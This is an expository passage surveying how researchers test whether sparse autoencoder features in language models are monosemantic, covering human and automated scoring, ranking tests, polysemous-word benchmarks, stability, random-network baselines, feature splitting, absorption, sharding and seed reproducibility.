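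## Tests of whether a feature responds to one thing

In most tests of monosemanticity, researchers look only at the text that activates a feature. By Ayonrinde and Millière's definition, coherent text is evidence that a feature has one meaning but can't establish it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers choose the text and how well a meaningless feature would do on the same test.

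### Blind human ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any metric they had. One of them, Adam Jermyn, gave the blind ratings mentioned earlier. The researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary because these were never or almost never active.

For each feature or neuron, Jermyn formed an interpretation from the text that activated it and from the next tokens that it made more likely. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the predicted next tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. The maximum was 14. (One more point was available if the next tokens that didn't fit had clearly smaller effects than those that did, but only when the fit was imperfect.)

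A rater scored different ranges of activation separately. The median score for features was 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about what it represented. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

A difference of 12 points on a 14-point scale is too large to attribute to one person's taste. It is less clear how well the score measures whether a feature has a single meaning, because the total combines several qualities. A feature whose activating tokens all fit one specific idea, but whose effects on the next token are unrelated to it, would get 3 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 11 points and count as quite interpretable. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since learned features are usually active on far fewer tokens than neurons are, and Jermyn might sometimes have guessed which kind he was rating.

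### Predicting activations from an explanation

Automated interpretation replaces the human rater with a language model. In the version Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, one model, the *explainer*, reads text on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. A second model, the *judge*, sees only the explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The score is higher when these predictions are closer to the feature's actual activity.

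Bricken and colleagues used Claude both to write an explanation of each feature and to predict the feature's activations from that explanation. For each feature, Claude predicted the activation on every token of 60 nine-token passages, or 540 tokens in all. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activations, which compares only their order, so predictions of 1, 2 and 8 score perfectly against true activations of 2, 3 and 4. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined, and the researchers recorded a score of zero.

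Purely random passages wouldn't have worked, because a feature that is active on one token in a thousand would probably be active on at most one of the 540 tokens. Half of the passages therefore came from across the feature's range of activation, with weights to correct for this selection. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons.

Bricken and colleagues then used the same explanations to predict what the features do to the output. They gave Claude a list of possible next tokens, half of them the ones the feature boosted most and half random. Claude judged which ones the feature should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is equivalent to knowing 48% of the answers for features and 16% for neurons, and guessing the rest.

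The 74% is modest, but in one way it is better evidence than the correlations. The autoencoder learned its features without information about their effects on the next token, so its training didn't force those effects to match the text that activates each feature.

A low score on either test doesn't show that a feature has several meanings, because the explainer may have missed its single meaning. One feature in the same dictionary seemed to be active on an arbitrary selection of base64 strings, until the researchers realised that these strings encoded ordinary text. The explanation "some base64 strings" would have given the judge little help in telling which strings activate the feature, even though the feature has a single meaning.

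A high score shows only that the explanation is accurate. An accurate explanation can still describe two things, such as "Korean text or HTTP requests", so someone has to check that it describes only one.

### Detection and fuzzing

Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting a strength for every token in a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features at 2023 prices. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper scores that require only yes-or-no answers from the judge. For *detection*, the judge reads the explanation and a set of passages, then decides which passages the feature is active in. For *fuzzing*, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

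Each score reveals mistakes that the other can miss. Suppose the explainer describes the imagined feature for "the" in mathematical text only as "mathematical text". The judge would do well at detection, because nearly every mathematical passage contains "the". Fuzzing would expose the mistake if the researchers marked the word "function" in some passages, because the judge would wrongly accept those marks. If the explainer instead writes "the word *the*", the judge would do well at fuzzing as long as the wrong marks fall on other words, but badly at detection, because it would pick almost every English passage.

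Neither score uses the strength of the activation. A feature that is strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other bridges counts as active on all of them, so the explanation "bridges" would get a perfect score.

Testing on random tokens can also fail to expose a bad explanation of a rare feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. A judge that always answers "not active" would then be right every time, so any explanation would seem perfect, including the incomplete "Socrates".

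Because a feature may rarely be active in ordinary text, researchers can add active examples to the test on purpose, but the judge's accuracy then no longer applies to ordinary text. Suppose half of the examples are active, and the judge correctly accepts 90% of these and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Its accuracy is 94.5%. If the feature is active on one token in 10,000 in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the tokens the judge accepts there would be active.

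### Why the strongest examples mislead

A neuron's strongest examples can hide its other meanings, and which meaning they show can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. They read the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset and often found an obvious common theme. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences shared a different theme.

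A neuron that responds to two things can seem to respond to only one if its top examples all come from one collection of text. Suppose dates and song titles have directions at right angles to each other, and a neuron's direction is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A date at strength 5 gives a reading of 4, and a song title at strength 5 gives a reading of 3. The neuron's top 20 examples will all be dates in an encyclopedia full of dates, but all song titles on a music forum where people seldom mention dates.

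Automated interpretation has the same weakness if the explainer and the judge both work with top examples. For example, if the explainer writes "song titles" and the judge is given song titles and random text, the explanation gets a high score. According to Bricken and colleagues, the mixture of top and random examples that Bills and colleagues used mainly tests whether the judge can tell a rare feature's large activations from zero. Sampling the whole range of activation helps, but it can't reveal a meaning that is absent from the dataset, so a careful test also needs several kinds of text.

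### Ranking examples by strength

Zhang and Wang designed a test called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), in which every question covers the feature's whole range of activation. As before, an explainer writes an explanation from examples on which the feature is highly active. The judge then sees the explanation and three new examples, one each from the low, middle and high groups of the feature's activations, and ranks them by activation strength. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order is right. Three examples have six possible orders, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

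Zhang and Wang choose the groups by rank so that a single outlier can't distort them. An earlier method divided the range from zero to the maximum into, say, ten equal intervals. If a feature's activations are usually between 1 and 9 but its maximum is 100, the usual activations all fall into the lowest interval, and the judge never has to tell them apart.

A check of DAME used 80 synthetic features and swapped the descriptions of high and middle activations in each explanation. DAME gave the correct explanation a higher score than the swapped one for all 80 features. The method with equal intervals did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. The comparison is a little unfair to the yes-or-no scores, because both explanations listed the same inputs as active. The check shows that DAME measures whether an explanation gets the strengths right, which is useful, but it doesn't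 show whether DAME can detect a second meaning, because swapping the strengths doesn't introduce one.

#### Do the most active features score worse?

The "dominance" in the name is a feature's share of the total activation on a token. If three features are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Zhang and Wang averaged these shares over many tokens and divided each dictionary's features into quarters. They evaluated more than 600 dictionaries and sampled over 28,000 features.

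The judge ranked the examples perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that the features that contribute most are systematically less monosemantic.

The difference is statistically significant, but it averages only 2.3 percentage points. By their measure of effect size, it is about 0.28 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The *p*-value is very low (about 7 in 100 million) because there are so many dictionaries. About a third of them don't show the difference at all, and its size varies widely between kinds of autoencoder.

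| Kind of autoencoder | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |

(A Matryoshka autoencoder learns nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations alone. P-annealing gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.)

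The difference is largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 points. It disappears for JumpReLU and gated autoencoders, where the dominant features do slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. This reflects poorly on both designs. The difference disappears for JumpReLU only because its other features do as badly as its dominant ones, which have the lowest score in their column. Zhang and Wang suspect that their default settings left too many features active in these dictionaries.

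To rule out other explanations for the overall difference, they gave the explainer longer instructions, compared only features that were active about equally often, and combined two explainers with two judges on six of the dictionaries. The difference persisted each time. The most persuasive check used 210 dictionaries trained on synthetic data with known concepts, and involved no language model. In these dictionaries, the dominant features were less likely than the others to be active within a single concept.

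A low score on the ranking test can still come from a poor explanation rather than polysemanticity. A feature might respond only to Arabic script, but more or less strongly depending on how far into a word the token is. The explanation "Arabic script" would be correct, but the judge couldn't use it to rank three Arabic examples. After the same correction for guessing as before, the judge's accuracy was 54% for dominant features and 57% for the rest. Both figures are far below 100%, which seems more important than the difference between them, but the test can't show how much of the shortfall comes from features with several meanings.

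### One word with two meanings

Researchers don't need explanations if they have text with labelled concepts. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi and colleagues used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" appears in one sentence about astronauts and another about the gap between someone's teeth.

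They ran each pair of sentences through GPT-2 small and compared the most active feature on the shared word in the two sentences. Ideally, this feature should be the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. They measured both, along with some combined scores. *Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, *specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, and *precision* is the share of pairs with the same top feature whose meanings match. "Specificity" is used differently here than it is for Arabic script.

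An autoencoder that activates features at random has the highest possible specificity, because its top feature is nearly always different. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend accuracy or the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

F1 can also be misleading, because a dictionary can score 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. If it had one feature for each word, whatever the word meant, the top feature would match within all 1,112 pairs, giving a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

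This matters for the study's most striking result, that ReLU autoencoders had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The newer designs reconstruct activations better for a given sparsity, so the researchers take the result as a warning against judging autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity alone. The warning is sensible, but a higher F1 doesn't necessarily come from separating meanings better. The TopK autoencoders also kept between 96 and 384 features per token, while most released dictionaries keep around 50 or 100, so the ranking might be different at normal levels of sparsity.

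Accuracy is safer to interpret. It rose with dictionary size until there were about 64 features for each of the layer's 768 dimensions, then levelled off. Specificity began to rise around the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers. It was higher for the output of an attention block than for the MLP output or the residual stream in the same layer. Attention brings information from the rest of the sentence to the word, so it makes sense that different meanings would show up there. However, the attention features had a lower F1, which suggests that some of them also differed between sentences where the meaning was the same.

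The labels distinguish meanings at a fixed level of detail. The dataset labels "an open space in the jungle" and the space between someone's teeth as the same meaning. A dictionary with separate features for clearings and for small gaps would get this pair wrong, even if both features were monosemantic.

Comparing only the top feature is another weakness, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. To see what the top features represent, they calculated which next tokens each one makes more likely. For "space", the results fit the two meanings well, with "flight" and "gravity" for one and "occupied" and "vacated" for the other. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the list begins with "oons", "istics" and "oon", the endings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The top feature there seems to represent a word that starts with "ball", but it would still pass the test because the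 sports sentence had a different top feature.

### Scores for a labelled concept

Two other scores use labels for many examples of a concept instead of pairs of sentences. Fereidouni and colleagues compare a feature's activations on different concepts using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),$$

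where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a feature that is active on 90% of Arabic tokens and 10% of Hebrew ones, ignoring strengths, it is 0.53.

A feature can separate two concepts and still respond to both. Suppose a feature always has strength 2 on Korean text and strength 8 on HTTP requests. The two distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is 1, the best possible value, and anyone who knows the strength can tell which of the two is present.

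Härle and colleagues proposed the *Feature Monosemanticity Score* in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025). It depends on how well a classifier can recognise a concept from the features, and on how much adding or removing features changes its performance. If a single feature holds all the information about Arabic script, a classifier should do well with that feature alone, do badly without it, and gain little from others.

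This is a good test of whether a single feature represents a concept, but a less direct test of whether that feature responds only to that concept. If a dictionary contains three Arabic-script features, each could respond only to Arabic script, yet removing one would make little difference because the classifier could use the other two. A feature that responds to both Arabic script and DNA would still do well on a dataset that contains no DNA. Any score based on labels has this second limitation, because it can detect only the extra meanings that someone thought to include.

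### Scores without labels

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, try to test features without labels. They work with images, for which a label-free method already exists. That method uses a separate model to convert all the images that activate a feature into vectors, then averages the cosines between pairs of vectors. High cosines are supposed to mean that the images are alike.

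The score depends heavily on which model produces the vectors. The average cosine between images, related or not, is 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with the vision model DINOv3, so features score higher with CLIP.

Filus and Pokuciński's own score, the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score*, uses only the dictionary. They describe each image by the set of features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. The score of a feature is the average overlap between these sets, over pairs of images that both activate it:

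$$s_k = \operatorname{average}\ \frac{|B_m \cap B_n|}{|B_m \cup B_n|} ,$$

where $B_m$ and $B_n$ are the sets for images $m$ and $n$. If one image activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three features out of five, and the overlap is 0.6.

The scores had a correlation above 0.75 with those from the embedding method for 16 of 18 dictionaries when DINOv3 supplied both the activations and the vectors. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Dictionaries with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy on a class of images when the researchers removed the most relevant feature for that class, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.84. For CLIP, that relationship was no longer significant when they removed 16 or more features.

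A high overlap may show only that a feature is active in one kind of scene. A feature that is active on both beaks and feathers, which usually appear together, would get a high score despite responding to two things. A feature for the color red would get a low score despite its single meaning, because it could be active on fire engines, strawberries and sunsets, which have little else in common. This could be a bigger problem for language, where an Arabic-script feature should be active in news, recipes and comments in computer code. Filus and Pokuciński tested only dictionaries for image and image-text models, so their results don't show whether the agreement holds for language models.

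Sparsity also affects the score. Any two images in the average share at least the feature being scored, so their overlap is at least 1/19, or 0.053, if each has ten active features, and at least 1/127, or 0.008, if each has 64. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for TopK autoencoders with ten active features than for those with more, and part of that difference may come from the higher minimum.

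### Distinguishable directions

All of the scores so far are based on what a feature is active on. Hu and colleagues' *stability* measure instead starts from the geometry of the dictionary and scores how easily one can tell the directions apart. The name is unfortunate, because the measure has nothing to do with whether a feature survives retraining.

Stability is based on the coherence condition for unique decompositions, but it leaves out the worst cases, so that a single pair of similar directions doesn't decide the result. Hu and colleagues define $\mu_q$ as the cosine that a share $q$ of all pairs don't exceed, and $K_q$ as the number of active features that a share $q$ of inputs don't exceed. (The cosines use an inner product that they derive from the dictionary.) Stability is the largest $q$ for which

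$$\mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1} .$$

Suppose 90% of inputs have at most 20 active features. The right-hand side is then 1/39, or about 0.026. If 90% of pairs have cosines of at most 0.02, the condition holds at 90%. If 95% of inputs have at most 30 active features, the right-hand side at 95% is 1/59, or about 0.017. If the 95th-percentile cosine is 0.025, the condition fails at 95%, so the stability is between 90% and 95%.

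Even a very high stability value allows many pairs of features to overlap. The dictionaries that Hu and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B have about 221,000 features and so about 24 billion pairs. With a stability of 99.8%, around 50 million of those pairs could have arbitrarily similar directions.

To compare stability with monosemanticity, Hu and colleagues drew ten random features from each layer and up to ten random inputs that activated each one. A feature's score was the share of these inputs in the largest group with a common meaning. If eight of ten inputs were about chemistry, the score was 0.8. For text, a language model grouped the inputs, with some manual checks. Choosing active inputs at random is a strength of this study because it avoids the problem with top examples.

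The rank correlation of 0.71 mentioned earlier comes from combining five kinds of autoencoder with eight dataset-model pairs, two of which involved image generators. Within individual models, the correlation was always positive but ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

That is a fairly strong association, but it may not mean that distinguishable directions make features monosemantic. On Wikipedia text, the average stability for Gemma 2 2B was 39% with TopK and 99.8% with BiJumpReLU, so much of the variation comes from the choice of autoencoder. A threshold that removes weak activations can raise both numbers. It reduces the number of active features, which relaxes the condition for stability. It also removes the activations least likely to fit a feature's main meaning, so a random sample of active inputs looks more coherent. A TopK autoencoder set to keep 50 features per token keeps all 50 even when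 some activate only weakly.

The correlation is also between whole dictionaries, so it does not show which features in a dictionary are monosemantic. Ten features per layer is a small sample. If individual feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.09.

The tests also give different results about which autoencoders are best. TopK came last in the comparison of F1 scores on polysemous words and had low stability in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. With DAME, the judge ranked examples correctly more often for TopK features than for JumpReLU ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and sparsity settings were different, but it would be unwise to choose an autoencoder based on any one of these scores.

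### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A test of monosemanticity should give lower scores to features from a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a version of their model that had shuffled weights, and many of its features each responded to a single token.

Other features from the shuffled model were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code or LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. The researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for these, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. That conclusion depends on people's interpretations of the features. The single-token features are more troubling, because a feature that is active on every "file" and nothing else has coherent inputs and would do well at detection and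 fuzzing, even though the shuffled model encodes nothing about files.

Heap and colleagues demonstrated a problem with automated scores in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the features received automated interpretation scores similar to those for trained models.

An autoencoder can find features that each respond to one token even when a transformer's layers add only noise. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so the token's identity is still there for the autoencoder to recover. These features are monosemantic in the sense that each responds to one thing, but they aren't evidence of anything the model has learned.

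The usual baselines for automated scores are too easy to beat. Comparing features with neurons shows that the autoencoder found better directions than the neuron axes, and comparing a judge with random guesses shows that the explanations contain some information. Neither comparison rules out a dictionary made up mostly of single-token features. To rule that out, researchers would have to run the same test on a model with the same architecture but random weights and report the difference, or leave out of the score the features that a single token explains.

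The test with predicted next tokens is much harder for a shuffled model to pass, because the weights that turn a feature into a prediction are shuffled as well. A feature for "file" would raise the scores of an arbitrary set of tokens, so a judge with a correct explanation of its inputs should be right only about half the time. The 74% that Bricken and colleagues found for their trained model is lower than many detection scores, but it is much less likely to come from the text alone.

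## Splitting, absorption and whether the same features are found again

A feature can do well on every test of monosemanticity and still be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same activations. Changing the size of the dictionary is enough to change the features. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary has several features where a smaller one has a single feature. When Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features had one that was active on base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

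The three features in the larger dictionary divide base64 sensibly. One is active on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers hadn't thought of this last distinction, and the feature had looked arbitrary until they decoded the strings.

That result gives some hope that larger dictionaries refine the coarse picture from smaller ones, until a large enough dictionary contains the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They looked for evidence against completeness and atomicity.

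### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Their method, *stitching*, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that contribution and now counts it twice, so the researchers replace the old counterparts with the new feature.

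The 1,536-feature dictionary has 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. One is for the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the closest directions in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. Where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error rises by only half as much. The same pattern holds on average across all 657 features.

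This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a true set of features could still exist, with larger dictionaries filling the gaps. Some features in the larger dictionaries also closely resembled *several* features in the smaller one, which is harder to reconcile with a true set. These features seemed to combine many into one, the reverse of splitting, as a single feature for "blue square" would if it replaced separate ones for "blue" and "square".

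To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt the direction for the Android operating system from features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the features used to rebuild a direction, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

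The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, however. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. It is also possible that the model has a direction for Einstein alone and adds the "scientist" direction whenever he comes up. A sparse autoencoder could then merge the two into one feature, and the meta-SAE would be undoing that merge rather than splitting a single direction in the model.

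These results are good evidence against training ever larger autoencoders to reach the true set of features, but weaker evidence that no such set exists. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as the one with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

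### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe how this kind of merging can stop a general feature from activating on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model adds a direction $s$ to every word that starts with S, and another direction $t$ to the word "short". Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Ignoring the rest of each word's meaning, the activation vector for "short" is $s+t$, while the vector for any other S-word is $s$.

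The natural dictionary has one feature for $s$ and one for $t$, and needs both on "short". In a sparser solution, the "short" feature writes $s+t$, and the feature for S-words uses the encoder direction $s-t$. The S-word feature still reads $(s-t)\cdot s = 1$ on most S-words, but on "short" it reads $(s-t)\cdot(s+t) = 0$. The reconstruction is still perfect, and "short" now needs only one active feature because the specific feature has *absorbed* the general one.

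Training can get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a range of solutions in which the general feature has the encoder direction $s-\delta t$ and the specific one writes $t+\delta s$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On "short", the two activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. If "short" makes up a share $p$ of all tokens, the average L1 penalty is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + (\text{share of other S-words}),$$

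so every increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty, and the reconstruction error stays at zero. (Their proof lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With the length fixed at 1, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, and the incentive remains.)

The argument depends only on a hierarchy in which the general feature is always present when the specific one is. In an experiment with four orthogonal features, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

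Varying the general feature's strength produced partial absorption. When both features were present at strength 1, the general one's activation was 0.22. It fell to 0.12 when the general feature's true strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. A weak activation can therefore come from a strongly present concept if another feature already accounts for most of it. This makes weak activations hard to interpret, as do interference and low confidence.

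#### The word "short" in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same thing in Gemma 2 2B by having it name the first letters of words, a task they chose because the right answer is always clear. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the words' activation vectors, then found the learned feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S" and detects such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large. It therefore contributes about as much of the S direction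 as feature 6510 would have.

The researchers checked this by removing features one at a time. For the word "short", removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature. When they first took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of it made no significant difference, so the information about the first letter was in the small component along the probe's direction.

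"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The count also stops at layer 17, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

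Splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. Another Gemma Scope dictionary has separate features for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. Anyone who wants to find all words starting with L can use both features, and a probe that combines them does much better than either alone. When a feature is absorbed, the words it misses may be spread across many features for individual words.

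### What an inactive feature shows

A dictionary may have no feature for a concept, which is one reason to distrust a report that nothing was active. Absorption is another, and it can affect a feature that may have passed every test so far. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a specific one for forged invoices. If the specific feature has absorbed the general one, the deception feature will be inactive on forged invoices, even if the model represents them as deceptive.

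These misses are also systematic. If the deception feature is active on 95% of a varied set of deceptive texts, the missing 5% could all be forged invoices, and the feature would never work for an auditor investigating invoice fraud. The Arabic-script feature described earlier may have a similar gap, because it was inactive on the prefix "al-" exactly where another Arabic-script feature was active.

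Projecting the whole reconstruction onto the general feature's decoder direction, instead of reading the feature's activation, partly avoids this problem. In the example with $s$ and $t$, the general feature's activation on "short" is 0, but the projection of the reconstruction onto $s$ is still 1. However, the projection also brings back the interference that the encoder and threshold are meant to remove. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe is probably better, and no Gemma Scope feature matched the probes on the first-letter task.

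Measurements across many dictionaries suggest that sensitivity and specificity trade off as L0 changes. In the sparsest Gemma Scope dictionaries, the first-letter features had few false alarms but missed many words. At a high L0, they missed few words but had many false alarms. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any value as optimal, because the results vary from letter to letter.

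More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured absorption in dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. For one ReLU dictionary with 16,000 features, the average absorption score was 4.1% with 5 million tokens, 2.1% with 50 million and 5.3% with 500 million. That dictionary had about 1,300 features active per token, and absorption increases with sparsity, so these low percentages are weak evidence about dictionaries with about 50 active features per token.

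### Sharding

With absorption, a general feature still exists, but there may be none when several features write nearly the same direction in different contexts, as in the earlier example of color. Zhang and Wang call this *sharding*. Their example from a real model is the pair of features in Pythia-160M for "the" and for possessives.

In the steering test, adding the first direction raised the score of "aim" by an average of 0.56, and adding the second raised it by 0.61. The cosine between their effects was 0.94, which was 0.47 higher than for control pairs with dissimilar decoder directions. The two features therefore affect the output in much the same way in this test, although a person reading their top examples would give them different names.

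A sharded dictionary contains fewer distinct directions than its size suggests. The usual statistics don't reveal this, because each shard is active on few tokens, the reconstruction is accurate, and no feature is dead.

Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature's active tokens were mostly a subset of the other's. They associate the first pattern with sharding and consider the second compatible with absorption. But absorption can also produce the first pattern. In the example with "short", full absorption makes the two features active on different tokens, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, so the pair would look like sharding. Telling the two apart requires checking whether one feature's context is a special case of the other's. This is true of "short" and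 words starting with S, but not of "whose" and "the".

### Two runs, two dictionaries

The differences between dictionaries described so far come from their size or sparsity. An autoencoder also starts from random weights, which depend on the random seed. If the features are really in the model, the choice of seed shouldn't matter much.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because the features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched the two autoencoders' features one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as *shared* if both matchings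 gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. Two dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Adding more seeds raised the share of matched features slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are not obviously noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to it and seemed to be active on short pieces of longer words. High detection scores are weak evidence that the model uses a feature, as the experiments with untrained networks showed.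 Still, a researcher with only one dictionary would miss some features that look as meaningful as the ones in it.

Agreement between autoencoders depends a good deal on how researchers train them. It falls with more features and a larger $K$, and rises with longer training. ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared.

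Starting autoencoders from the same random seed can also inflate the agreement between them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed, so similarities between these autoencoders may come partly from their initial weights rather than from the model.

#### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They could then estimate, for each feature, the probability that a new run would find it again. They counted it as found if any decoder direction in the new dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The average probability was about 75%. (This isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model, dictionary size and matching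 rule are different.)

Many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The features that rarely came back were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

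Removing unstable features made little difference. It harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their being active less often. Most of what a dictionary captures is therefore more reproducible than a count of features suggests. But an average over ordinary text gives little weight to anything rare, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

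Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable features concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable features, and that this part is roughly the same in every run. Runs with different seeds seem to divide the same region in different ways.

Two runs can cover the same region without any of their features matching. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets consist of three orthogonal unit vectors and span the same three dimensions. The highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so at a cut-off of 0.7 the two runs have no features in common.

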